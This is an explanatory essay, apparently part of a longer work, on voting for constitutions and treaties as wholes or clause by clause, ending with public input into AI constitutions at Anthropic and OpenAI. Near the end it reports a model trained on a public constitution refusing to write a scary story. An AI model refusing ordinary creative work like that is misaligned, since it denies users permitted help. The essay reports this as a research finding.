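Russia shows the weakness of that reply. Its 2020 law changed every chapter that parliament was allowed to amend, so the law would fall under the exception, even though parliament used the ordinary amendment procedure with a popular vote added. Russia's constitution also has a more demanding procedure, which involves a special constitutional assembly, but nobody has ever used it. The exception would be harder to abuse if it covered only drafts that had gone through a total-revision procedure.

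### Is a constitution one design?

People who defend a single vote argue that the parts of a constitution balance one another. A voter may accept a powerful president only if a powerful court can restrain that president. If the two were voted on separately, one could pass without the other, as with the childcare programme and its tax. Voters also could not sensibly answer 388 separate questions.

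The argument for a single vote is sound when clauses restrain or depend on each other, but a drafter can make the same claim for any clause, so the drafter has to explain what would go wrong if a particular one were missing. In Russia, a new limit of two terms in total could have balanced the president's larger powers, giving the country a stronger president for a shorter time. Resetting the sitting president's term count upset that balance by letting him hold those powers for up to 12 more years. The rest of the package did not need the reset either, since the lower house had unanimously approved the January draft without it. That vote also makes it unlikely that the reset was added to win somebody's support for the other clauses.

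A country can adopt a constitution as a single text and still vote separately on matters that do not depend on it, as the United States did. State conventions had to accept or reject the Constitution of 1787 as a whole, and several accepted it while recommending amendments. In 1789 Congress sent the states twelve amendments that they could ratify individually. By December 1791 enough states had ratified ten of them, now known as the Bill of Rights. The other two concerned the size of the House of Representatives and the pay of members of Congress. If Congress had offered all twelve as one package, a state that disliked the pay rule could have rejected it only by also rejecting protections such as freedom of speech.

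This was still not strictly clause-by-clause voting, since the First Amendment alone covers religion, speech, the press, assembly and petitions. The states could wait for the amendments because they already had a working government. A minority that would be in danger without guaranteed rights has to trust the majority if those rights are left to a later vote.

Switzerland's new constitution of 1999 mostly reorganised and updated existing law, and voters approved it as a whole with 59 per cent in favour. The government left its reforms of the courts and of citizens' initiatives out of that text. Voters approved the court reform separately in 2000, with 86 per cent, and the initiative reform in 2003, with 70 per cent. A single package might have lost the support of people who opposed only one of these reforms, and the constitution's smaller majority left less room for such losses.

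Guinea's referendum of September 2025 was a much harder case. The country had been under military rule since a 2021 coup. The junta's own transitional charter barred its members from standing for election, but the draft constitution dropped this ban and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. Opponents saw the draft as a way to keep the junta's leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, in power, and called for a boycott. Officially, 89 per cent voted yes, and Doumbouya won the presidency in December. Voters who wanted an end to military rule had a poor alternative to voting yes, because rejecting the draft would have left the junta in power without a constitution.

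Clause-by-clause voting on the draft would not have protected the ban, because the ban disappeared when the new constitution replaced the charter, and the draft had no clause removing it that voters could strike out. To decide on the ban separately, Guineans would have needed another question on whether the junta's promise not to stand should remain in force.

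## Package deals between governments

People who vote against a constitution have to live under it if it passes, but a government can usually refuse to join a treaty it dislikes. A package deal between governments therefore has to leave each of them better off, in its own judgement, than it would be with no deal.

Suppose state A wants its boats to fish in state B's waters, and B wants its lorries to use A's roads.

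| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue X: A's boats may fish in B's waters | +5 | −3 |
| Issue Y: B's lorries may use A's roads | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one matter in a negotiation depend on agreement on another. For example, government A would veto proposal Y alone, and government B would veto proposal X alone, but both accept the two together.

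Under majority rule, two of three voters could pass a pair of wasteful projects and leave the third to bear most of the cost. A veto would let the third voter block that pair, but packages that benefit everyone could still pass.

The drawback is that any party can hold out. B knows that A wants the deal and may demand part of A's gain before signing. An agreement worth 100 to everyone else can also fail because one state would lose 1 and nobody finds a way to compensate it.

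### Who can still lose

The table shows totals for whole countries. B's loss of 3 on fishing might combine a loss of 6 for its fishermen with a gain of 3 for people who buy fish. If B's government signed the deal to gain 5 for its lorry firms, the fishermen would be 6 worse off unless it compensated them.

Groups that hope to benefit from a linked clause also need a way to enforce it. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* examines environmental groups' positions on American trade negotiations. According to Lee, linkage can win their support when they can rely on international organisations to collect information on compliance and to mobilise if enforcement fails.

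States outside the deal have no veto over it. If A's boats crowd out those of state C, C may lose 5 while A and B gain only 4 between them. An excluded party that does have a veto can make the deal collapse. Teasdale (2012) describes how in 2008 Britain stopped blocking a European Union law on working time and accepted another on agency workers, in return for concessions on both. The European Parliament, which was not party to the bargain, refused the concessions, so the working-time law failed.

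A state may sign a deal and still end up worse off than before the talks began. Suppose A already protects B militarily, which is worth 8 to B, and threatens to stop unless B makes a tariff cut from which B would lose 3. B agrees, because losing 3 is better than losing 8. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) thought that most of the well-known proposals for linkage had this kind of motive, with countries trying to use their power over one issue as leverage on others. The paper also gave a second reason to link issues, the mutual exchange in the table, which lets countries complete more agreements that benefit both sides.

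### When another issue wrecks the deal

In negotiation, the zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy this zone. Suppose A and B are about to sign the deal on boats and lorries when A insists on adding a naval base, which is worth 1 to A and −4 to B. B's gain of 2 becomes a loss of 2, so B walks away, even though both wanted the original deal.

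Raising the base does little harm if A and B can drop it when it gets in the way, because the old deal is still available. The harm comes when they cannot drop it, perhaps because A's leaders have promised their voters a base or because the rules of the talks require the parties to settle everything together. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call such a requirement a "tie-in". Each new issue also brings in more ministries and experts. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early writers on linkage stressed these transaction costs.

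Linkage can also help governments keep their promises. Suppose that by breaking a tariff agreement, a government would gain 4 at once and lose 7 later, when its partner stops cooperating. By breaking a pollution agreement, it would gain 6 and lose 5. If the agreements are separate, the government keeps the tariff agreement and breaks the pollution agreement. If breaking either one ends both, a government that breaks one may as well break the other too. It would then gain 10 and lose 12, so it keeps both.

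This works only if the gains from cheating simply add up. If cheating on tariffs makes cheating on pollution more profitable, so that doing both gains 13, the government will break the linked agreement. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* therefore recommends linking issues that are separable or that substitute for each other. For issues that reinforce each other, it may be better to give each to a different independent agency. Dependence was a reason for voters to keep the childcare programme and its tax together, because a package can make it easier to choose a sensible combination, but between governments it can make that combination harder to enforce.

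### The Law of the Sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is the largest package of this kind. About 160 states negotiated it between 1973 and 1982. Coastal states wanted wider territorial waters and control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their warships and submarines to pass freely through straits. Poorer states wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed, which no country owns.

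Some of these issues depended on one another. Widening territorial waters from 3 miles to 12 would have given coastal states control over more than a hundred straits, so a naval power could not judge the wider limit without knowing the rules on passage. Mining in the deep ocean had much less to do with either. The political scientist Ernst Haas called the package "premature" in 1980, because its topics had little in common except water. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes and rejects this judgement. Haas seems wrong about straits but right about mining, which was closer to a logroll in which poorer states got a say over the seabed in return for accepting what the naval powers wanted.

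The mining rules nearly caused the Convention to fail. The conference had tried to work by consensus, but the United States called for a vote in April 1982, and the text passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. The vote did not bind any state, since a treaty applies only to states that choose to join. President Reagan refused to sign because of the mining rules, and most other industrial states signed but did not ratify, as *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which the Convention set up to manage mining, also names the dispute over mining as the main reason the United States, Germany and Britain rejected the package.

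In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the rules on navigation anyway, as established custom, and claimed its own 200-mile zone. The United States got much of what it wanted from the package without accepting the part it disliked. A state can do this with rules that others will observe towards everyone, such as free passage, but it is harder with benefits that members can keep for themselves, such as seats on the body that regulates mining.

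By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. But nearly all of them were developing countries, so the new mining authority would have had little money and no members with the technology to mine. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that dropped the forced transfer of mining technology and the limits on production. States must read the two as a single text, and the 1994 agreement prevails where they conflict. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. Governments had in effect kept most of the Convention and rewritten the one part that blocked agreement, which they could have done twelve years earlier.

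The US Senate has still not approved the Convention, and the clause that led Reagan to refuse it more than forty years ago is still in dispute. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would issue its own licences for deep-sea mining (Grist's *The International Seabed Authority's war with itself* (2025)). *Outside the Rules* (2026), a briefing for the International Seabed Authority's council by the Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace Mexico, which oppose such mining, describes a "direct collision" between the American plans and the international rules.

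### Opting out of a single clause

Many treaties let states join without accepting every clause. A state can do this by making a *reservation*, a statement that exempts it from a clause or changes how the clause applies to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, states may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Reservations bring in states that would have rejected the whole treaty over one clause.

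The exemption is normally reciprocal. If A exempts its ships from inspection by B, B may exempt its ships from inspection by A. This discourages reservations when both states want the same thing from the clause, but does little to discourage them in human rights treaties. If a state refuses to give women equal inheritance rights, other states gain nothing by denying those rights to their own citizens.

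It also does not protect a trade across clauses. Suppose A and B put their deal on boats and lorries into a treaty, and A makes a reservation to the clause on lorries. A no longer has to admit B's lorries, and B no longer has to admit A's, which A may not care about. But B still has to admit A's boats. A gains 5 and B loses 3, just as the inland legislators lost when the governor struck out their road and kept the harbour. B can refuse treaty relations with A, but that means giving up the rest of the treaty too.

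Treaties that rest on such trades therefore tend to forbid reservations. Article 309 of the Law of the Sea Convention bars any that the text does not expressly permit. States may opt out of binding rulings on a few sensitive matters, such as sea boundaries and military activities, and China did so in 2006. The treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which came into force in January 2026, has a similar ban. Its negotiators also worked from a package, whose four elements they had fixed in 2011 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–30 August 2019* (2019)). The drawback of a ban is that a state with one serious objection has to stay out altogether, as the United States did in 1982.

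### The single undertaking in trade talks

Governments have used packages in world trade talks, with very different results. They negotiate in long rounds that cover many goods and rules at once. In a *single undertaking*, no part is final until they agree on every part, and each government then accepts the whole result.

According to *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), both the Tokyo Round (1973–1979) and the Uruguay Round (1986–1994) began with this aim. The Tokyo Round ended in ten agreements, and countries could choose which to join. The United States had said it needed farm reform but had excluded its own farm protection from the negotiations, so other countries had little reason to believe it.

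In the Uruguay Round, the United States offered to negotiate over its own protected farm products. Latin American countries walked out of a meeting in 1990 and refused to negotiate on anything until the richer countries offered real farm reform. The following year Arthur Dunkel, the head of the trade organisation GATT, issued a draft that combined all the parts into a single text. Japan's export association endorsed the draft at once and urged its government to make concessions on farming. Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports, and the European Union agreed to cut farm subsidies by 20 per cent.

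The round also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a country that wanted to join had to accept nearly all the new agreements. These included rules on patents and copyright that were costly for many poorer countries, which hoped in return to sell more textiles and farm goods. But the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT treaty, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guarantees of access to the two largest markets. Some governments may therefore have signed because refusing had become worse, as in the example of military protection.

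The Doha Round, which began in 2001, was also a single undertaking. Talks broke down in 2003, partly because many developing countries refused to negotiate on investment, competition and government purchasing. Members dropped those three issues in 2004, which removed one obstacle but also took away some of what Europe and Japan had hoped to gain in return for farm reform. The talks broke down again in 2008 over how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. Members also had less to fear from failure than in 1994, because they would keep their existing rights.

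Members then began to take single agreements out of the package. In 2013 they agreed on trade facilitation, which means simpler and faster customs procedures. It was a good candidate for a separate deal because most countries gain from moving goods through their ports faster, and poorer countries could take extra time and get help to comply. Even so, India refused in 2014 to let the agreement go forward until it had better assurances about its public food stocks. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member could link the issues again by blocking the agreement.

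The agreement on trade facilitation came into force in 2017. Members also agreed in 2015 to end farm export subsidies and in 2022 to limit some fishing subsidies. Smaller groups of members have negotiated their own agreements, but they need every member's consent to add these to the WTO's rules. More than 120 members support an agreement on making investment easier, but India and a few others blocked it in 2024. By 2026, 25 years after the Doha Round began, members had still not completed it as a package.

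### Linked talks on farm trade and alliances

Davis compared 267 cases in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to open a farm market between 1970 and 1999. Each case concerned one product or group of products in one negotiation. Davis rated the link between farming and other sectors from 0, for talks on farming alone, to 3, for an all-or-nothing package such as the Uruguay Round. Each case ended in no, minor or major liberalisation.

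| | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 153 | 114 |
| Effect of the strongest link on the chance of major liberalisation | +70 points | +41 points |
| Effect of a legal ruling against the policy | +66 points | no clear effect |

The effects are in percentage points and allow for other influences, such as economic growth and American threats. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) also finds that formal links encouraged liberalisation in both places. The explanation is that a package gives exporters a reason to lobby against farmers, as Japanese exporters did in 1991. By contrast, Japan refused even small concessions on fish in 1998, in Asia-Pacific talks that covered many sectors but let each country choose what to accept.

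This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. About 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones came from the Uruguay Round, so many of the strongly linked cases share the same negotiation, leaders and economic conditions. Anything else unusual about that round could explain part of the effect. In Japan, a ruling that a single policy broke the trade rules worked about as well as a package, which suggests that linkage is not the only way to overcome a strong lobby. Complaints that had not reached a ruling had no clear effect there.

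Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, examined whether states negotiating a military alliance were more likely to reach agreement when the package included a trade offer. Most researchers had studied only signed treaties, which cannot show whether such linkage helps states agree. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed talks and compared talks that included a trade offer with similar talks that did not. From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

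*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) estimates that trade offers raised the chance of agreement by at most 23 percentage points. This estimate allows for the fact that historians may not have recorded every trade offer in failed talks, which would make offers look more successful than they were. The article also finds that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points between 1815 and 1859, when many governments distrusted free trade. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain against rebels in its colonies if Spain opened those colonies to British trade, and Spain refused.

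That contrast fits the theory, because adding an issue helps only if the other side values it. But only 12 of the 308 negotiations in the full set included trade offers, so a few different outcomes could change either result. Poast also urges caution about the earlier period. States may also have offered trade mainly to partners they already expected to win over.

There is some evidence that linked alliances last better. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, examined states that lay between two hostile rivals and were in unusual danger of invasion. Those whose alliances included trade terms suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke the alliance terms less often. Trade may have given the allies more to lose, but they may have offered it only to states they already meant to defend.

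### Testing when a link helps

To tell helpful links between issues from harmful ones, researchers need records of failed talks as well as successful ones. Konken and Lee (2020) have collected such records for trade and investment agreements in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, and count 19 failures and 42 successes among American attempts to negotiate investment treaties. Researchers could add which issues were on the table at each stage and, once archives open, how much each government privately valued each issue. Linkage should help most when a state's losses on one issue are smaller than its gains on another, and should do harm when its losses on one issue exceed its gains on all the others.

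Researchers could also follow the issues that negotiators remove from a package. If the removed issue and the remaining ones all pass soon afterwards, the link was probably blocking them. If the removed issue passes and the others fail, the others may have depended on it for support. Trade facilitation is hard to classify because the farm talks were already stuck before 2013, made some progress afterwards, and then stalled again.

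Laboratory experiments could separate these explanations better. Researchers could give negotiators known gains and losses, then randomly require some groups to settle all the issues together and let others settle them one at a time. This would show how the rule itself affects bargaining but leave out the exporter lobbying that Davis considers essential.

The WTO's fishing agreement will be a small real-world test of whether linking issues helps governments agree. It covers subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overused stocks, but members postponed the harder question of subsidies that expand fishing fleets. The agreement came into force in September 2025 and will lapse after four years unless members settle that question or decide to keep the agreement anyway. The link will have helped if the deadline produces a wider agreement, but if members cannot finish the second agreement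 and let the first lapse, they will lose rules they had already accepted.

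## Approving an AI constitution whole or clause by clause

An *AI constitution* is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model and judge its answers. Anthropic uses one for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a longer document with a similar purpose, the Model Spec. Unlike governments, which can read a whole treaty before they sign it, members of the public who help to write these rules have usually judged only fragments, and a company has assembled the text afterwards.

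Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. First, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the constitution's principles. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the answer in each pair that better fits a single principle, drawn at random from the constitution. Further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

Principles can be bundled at three stages. First, people may vote on single principles, a whole text or a model's answers. Whoever turns the votes into a text then decides which principles to include and which to merge. Finally, the developer trains one model on the whole text, so its users get all the principles together.

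### A constitution built from separate votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on principles from the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

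Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 remained. On average, each participant voted on fewer than 40.

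Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a consensus score by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, so for the same average support, the score is higher when support is even across groups. With two groups, a statement that 70 per cent of each group agree with scores 0.49, while one that 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree with scores 0.45.

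The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they included the 95 highest-scoring public statements, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement in each, and no statement could get in with less than 72 per cent in either. The agreement required also depended on how many groups Polis sorted participants into. With three groups, a statement with equal support in each would have needed about 90 per cent agreement to meet the same cut-off.

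*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed far more than a simple majority. One with 80 per cent agreement in both groups would have scored 0.64, which was below the cutoff. The greater problem is that the method excludes whatever people disagree about. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus, so the constitution gave the model no direct guidance on that choice, and its answer depended on the rest of its training.

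### From statements to principles

Next, the researchers merged similar statements, leaving 75 principles. Three people worked independently and settled their differences by consensus, but each merger still created a small bundle. One principle, for example, combines encouraging the common good, inspiring peaceful dialogue and helping communities flourish. If 85 per cent of people agreed with each of the three original statements, as few as 55 per cent might agree with all of them.

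The researchers also had to turn statements into instructions for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who wants a model to show basic respect may not want it to always prefer the more respectful of two answers, especially if the blunter one is more useful. Participants never voted on the merged principles, the new wording or the finished text.

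Huang and colleagues trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, which they called the Standard constitution. The training was otherwise the same, and about half of the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of an established test, and the two models performed almost equally in language and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the Standard model on harmlessness. That margin was barely significant, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

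*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reasonably concludes that Anthropic proved public constitution-making technically feasible. But these tests cannot show whether the participants would have approved the text or liked the model. The raters were a separate group, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### Ten principles with 90 per cent approval

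Suppose 100 people vote on ten principles, and each principle gets 90 votes in favour and ten against. The number of people who accept the whole list could still be anywhere from zero to 90.

| Who objects | People who accept all ten principles |
|---|---|
| The same ten people object to everything | 90 |
| Objections to each principle are independent | about 35 |
| Every person objects to exactly one principle | 0 |

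In the last case, a vote on the whole text could go either way. If everyone rejects the text over their one objection, it fails 0 to 100. If everyone accepts it because they agree with the other nine principles, it passes 100 to 0. The votes on the separate principles would be the same either way.

If the 75 principles in the Public constitution had 90 per cent support on average, the average participant would not have agreed with seven or eight of them. With support that high, the rule of three-fourths guarantees that most people do not lose on most principles, but we can't infer from it whether they would accept the text as a whole.

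Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes, so researchers can look for signs that the same people object to many statements. But the evidence is thin, because if participants' votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, fewer than 20 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

The whole text can also pass when each principle would fail on its own, as with the council's library, pool and night bus. If 51 of 100 people each like six of the ten principles, in different combinations, and the other 49 like none, the text can pass by 51 to 49 even though no principle has more than 31 supporters.

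A rider would be simpler to arrange. A developer could take nine principles that everyone wants and add a tenth that favours its own products. Even if 70 of 100 people dislike the tenth, all 100 may accept it to get the other nine. The consensus score in the 2023 experiment would have kept such a principle out, but a single vote on the finished text might not.

### Asking people to judge answers

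OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about a model's behaviour instead of its principles. It covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the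 responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations.

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. But it kept its restrictions on content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support for loosening them, because it feared large-scale political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, pending more research and product work.

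OpenAI reasonably argued against simply following the rankings, because participants judged answers one at a time, without considering how a rule might affect children or be used for mass manipulation. But under that argument the company makes the final decision, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

Judging answers also means judging packages, because each answer combines content, tone and length. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask what this means, and an annotator prefers the longer one, explaining in writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, this preference about tone could easily be mistaken for a preference for detail.

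OpenAI's participants had also rated separate criteria for each prompt, from −10 for something the answer should avoid to +10 for something it should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to build two lists. The full list has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. The core list keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it and another wanted relevant Islamic context, but the core list included neither request.

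In a follow-up with 982 people, the researchers scored new answers by adding up the criteria they met. Scores from both lists ranked about three quarters of answer pairs as the crowd did, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent of the time. So people's opinions of the parts help predict their opinion of the whole. Some of the errors may arise because criteria affect each other's value, but others surely come from differences between people. The core list did as well as the full one, but minorities may still have lost something when their criteria disappeared, because the crowd's average ranking also favours the dominant view.

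### Comparing two whole constitutions

Bell and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people judge a constitution differently from its parts. They compared two computer-generated constitutions of ten principles each. An existing method, Inverse Constitutional AI, produced one by inferring principles from the answers people preferred. The researchers' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, produced the other by also using people's reasons for those preferences and their general statements about how AI should behave.

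In the study, 51 people compared the two constitutions as wholes. Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the rest.

| | Whole texts: people who preferred Grounded / Inverse | Single principles: average rating out of 5, Grounded / Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 / 10 | 4.44 / 4.57 |
| Suitable for governing AI in the US | 40 / 10 | 4.39 / 4.44 |
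| Moral grounding | 43 / 2 | 3.90 / 3.96 |

About 80 per cent of people preferred the Grounded constitution, but its principles scored slightly lower than the other text's when people saw them one at a time. Most of the rating differences were not statistically significant.

The contents of the two texts suggest why. All ten principles in the Inverse constitution concern clear, detailed, relevant or polite answers. Hardly anyone objects to "Directly answer the user's specific request", which received the highest average score of all 20 principles. But once a text has that principle, several more about clarity and detail add little, and the Inverse constitution has nothing about truth or harm. People most often cited factual accuracy as their reason for choosing between the texts, although the principle on factual accuracy ranked only tenth when people rated principles alone. The value of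 a principle seems to depend on what the rest of the text already covers.

Bell and colleagues conclude that constitutions are more than the sum of their parts. The study is small, and its design may explain some of the contrast. Choosing between two texts forces people to notice differences, whereas most single principles scored above 4 out of 5, which left little room to separate them. People liked nearly all the principles, so the study does not show a majority accepting a package whose clauses it would reject.

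The researchers trained a model on each text and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The Grounded model made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for the other model. The ratings of single principles would have given a developer no reason to expect this difference.

Even so, the participants compared two candidate constitutions derived from other people's data rather than ratifying one, and no vote decided what went into either. Bell and colleagues say developers should discuss such texts with the people they affect and have them ratified before using them.

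### Which principle gives way?

Almost everyone may support honesty, privacy and helpfulness, but even a unanimous vote for each would not settle what an AI model should do when they conflict. Suppose two sisters share an account with a model, and one asks whether the other has mentioned being pregnant. Answering would be helpful but would reveal the other sister's conversation. If the model refuses to answer, the first sister may guess the truth. Denying that the subject came up would protect the secret better, but it would be dishonest.

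A constitution can settle it with an order of priority, but majorities may not agree on one. Suppose three people rank the principles as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honesty | privacy | helpfulness |
| 2 | privacy | helpfulness | honesty |
| 3 | helpfulness | honesty | privacy |

By 2 to 1, the voters rank honesty above privacy, privacy above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. This is a majority cycle, so whichever order a drafter chooses, a majority will prefer another. Any of these orders could still pass in a vote on the whole text if the alternative is no constitution.

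In the 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues included principles independently and left any trade-offs to the model. This could produce odd results. For example, when asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model wrote one. The Public constitution called for the "least scary" answer, but also for the most helpful and most creative one. People who agreed that an AI should not be scary may not have meant that it should refuse to write horror stories. The researchers chose prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the example does not show how common such refusals were.

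The training method also gives principles weights that nobody voted on. Because it draws one principle at random for each comparison, a topic that appears in more principles has more influence. Nine principles in the Public constitution mention honesty, truth, facts or misinformation, and one mentions privacy. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates partly to avoid such imbalances, but they could not remove the imbalances without deciding how much each topic should count.

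OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the hard safety rules, but they can change defaults such as tone. The Model Spec also resolves some conflicts between particular rules, such as when it says that a model should be warm and polite but should not tell white lies. OpenAI staff can comment on the document or propose changes, and people from across the company approve the final version. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in this hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

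A ballot could list all six possible orders of three principles, but ten principles have more than 3.6 million. It would be easier to ask people about specific conflicts, such as the sisters' shared account, and look for an order that fits most of their judgments. OpenAI's survey used cases of this kind, but it asked people to rank answers, not to say which principle should prevail.

### Approving the text in two stages

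As with national constitutions, the main argument for a vote on the whole text is that its parts affect one another. Voters who judge the whole text can see whether the principles leave something out, how the drafter worded them and which one prevails when two conflict. But a vote on the whole gives a company that drafts the text an agenda setter's power. It also requires people to read the text, which is realistic for ten principles but less so for a document as long as the Model Spec.

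Voting on each principle separately keeps out riders. It also suits large groups, since each person can vote on a small sample of the principles, and it shows where opinions divide. But it works badly when principles conflict with or repeat one another.

A mixed procedure could use each kind of vote for what it does best:

1. People vote on single principles and say whether their answer depends on what happens to another one.
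2. The drafters combine the principles with broad support, remove repetition, and add an order of priority illustrated with difficult cases.
3. People accept or reject the finished text, knowing exactly which rules will apply if they reject it.
4. People vote separately on contested principles. Where two of them depend on each other, the ballot offers a choice of combinations.

Switzerland took a similar approach with its 1999 constitution. For an AI constitution, the drafters would need to set the threshold for a "contested" principle before they saw the results. Otherwise, they could move a principle they liked into the main text. If the same minority lost every contested vote, a proportional method could give it some of the decisions.

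Some contested principles don't need a collective decision. If people disagree about whether a model should be formal or friendly, a default that each user can change avoids the dispute. This doesn't work for tailored political propaganda, because the people it targets can't change the user's settings.

*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests keeping disagreement visible by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined and revising the text over time. In the paper's simulations, the process still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body had good intentions. The simulations test how well the process resists sabotage, but do not show how real people would vote on the marked provisions or on the whole text.

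Developers have been slow to give the public a binding role. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey of research, found that major AI companies had explored democratic input but did not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* suggests that public institutions could take part, for example by letting people write principles or interpreting them in concrete cases. An independent body could also run the ballot, so the company would not decide which principles to group together.

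### Testing the two kinds of vote on the same people

Two of these risks have appeared in practice. Researchers and companies have changed the wording after the public gave its views, without asking the same people to approve the result. In one small study, Bell and colleagues found that ratings of single principles can miss a strong preference between whole texts. The other risks come from theory. None of these exercises recorded a public rejecting a constitution made of popular principles, accepting one with a principle that most people opposed, or forming a majority cycle over priorities.

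An experiment could test the first two by asking the same people about both the parts and the whole. Researchers would write a constitution of nine popular principles and a second version that adds a tenth, which most people had opposed in a pilot survey. Each participant would see one version, vote on every principle and on the whole text, and say how much each principle mattered to them. Half would vote on the whole text first, in case the order affected their answers.

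If people who object to one principle usually still accept the whole text, there is little danger of a list of popular principles being rejected. If adding the tenth principle barely reduces approval, riders are a serious danger. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points. They could also tell half the participants that rejection would leave the developer's current rules in force, and the other half that it would leave the model with no written constitution. A large gap in approval between the two halves would show that a "yes" depends heavily on the alternative.

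To test priorities, the researchers could give different groups the same principles in different orders and train a model on each version. Participants would judge the models' answers to difficult cases, such as the sisters' shared account, without knowing which model gave which answer. If people disliked the answers from a model trained on the order they had approved, their vote on the text would be a poor guide to what they wanted from the model, and developers would do better to ask them about cases.
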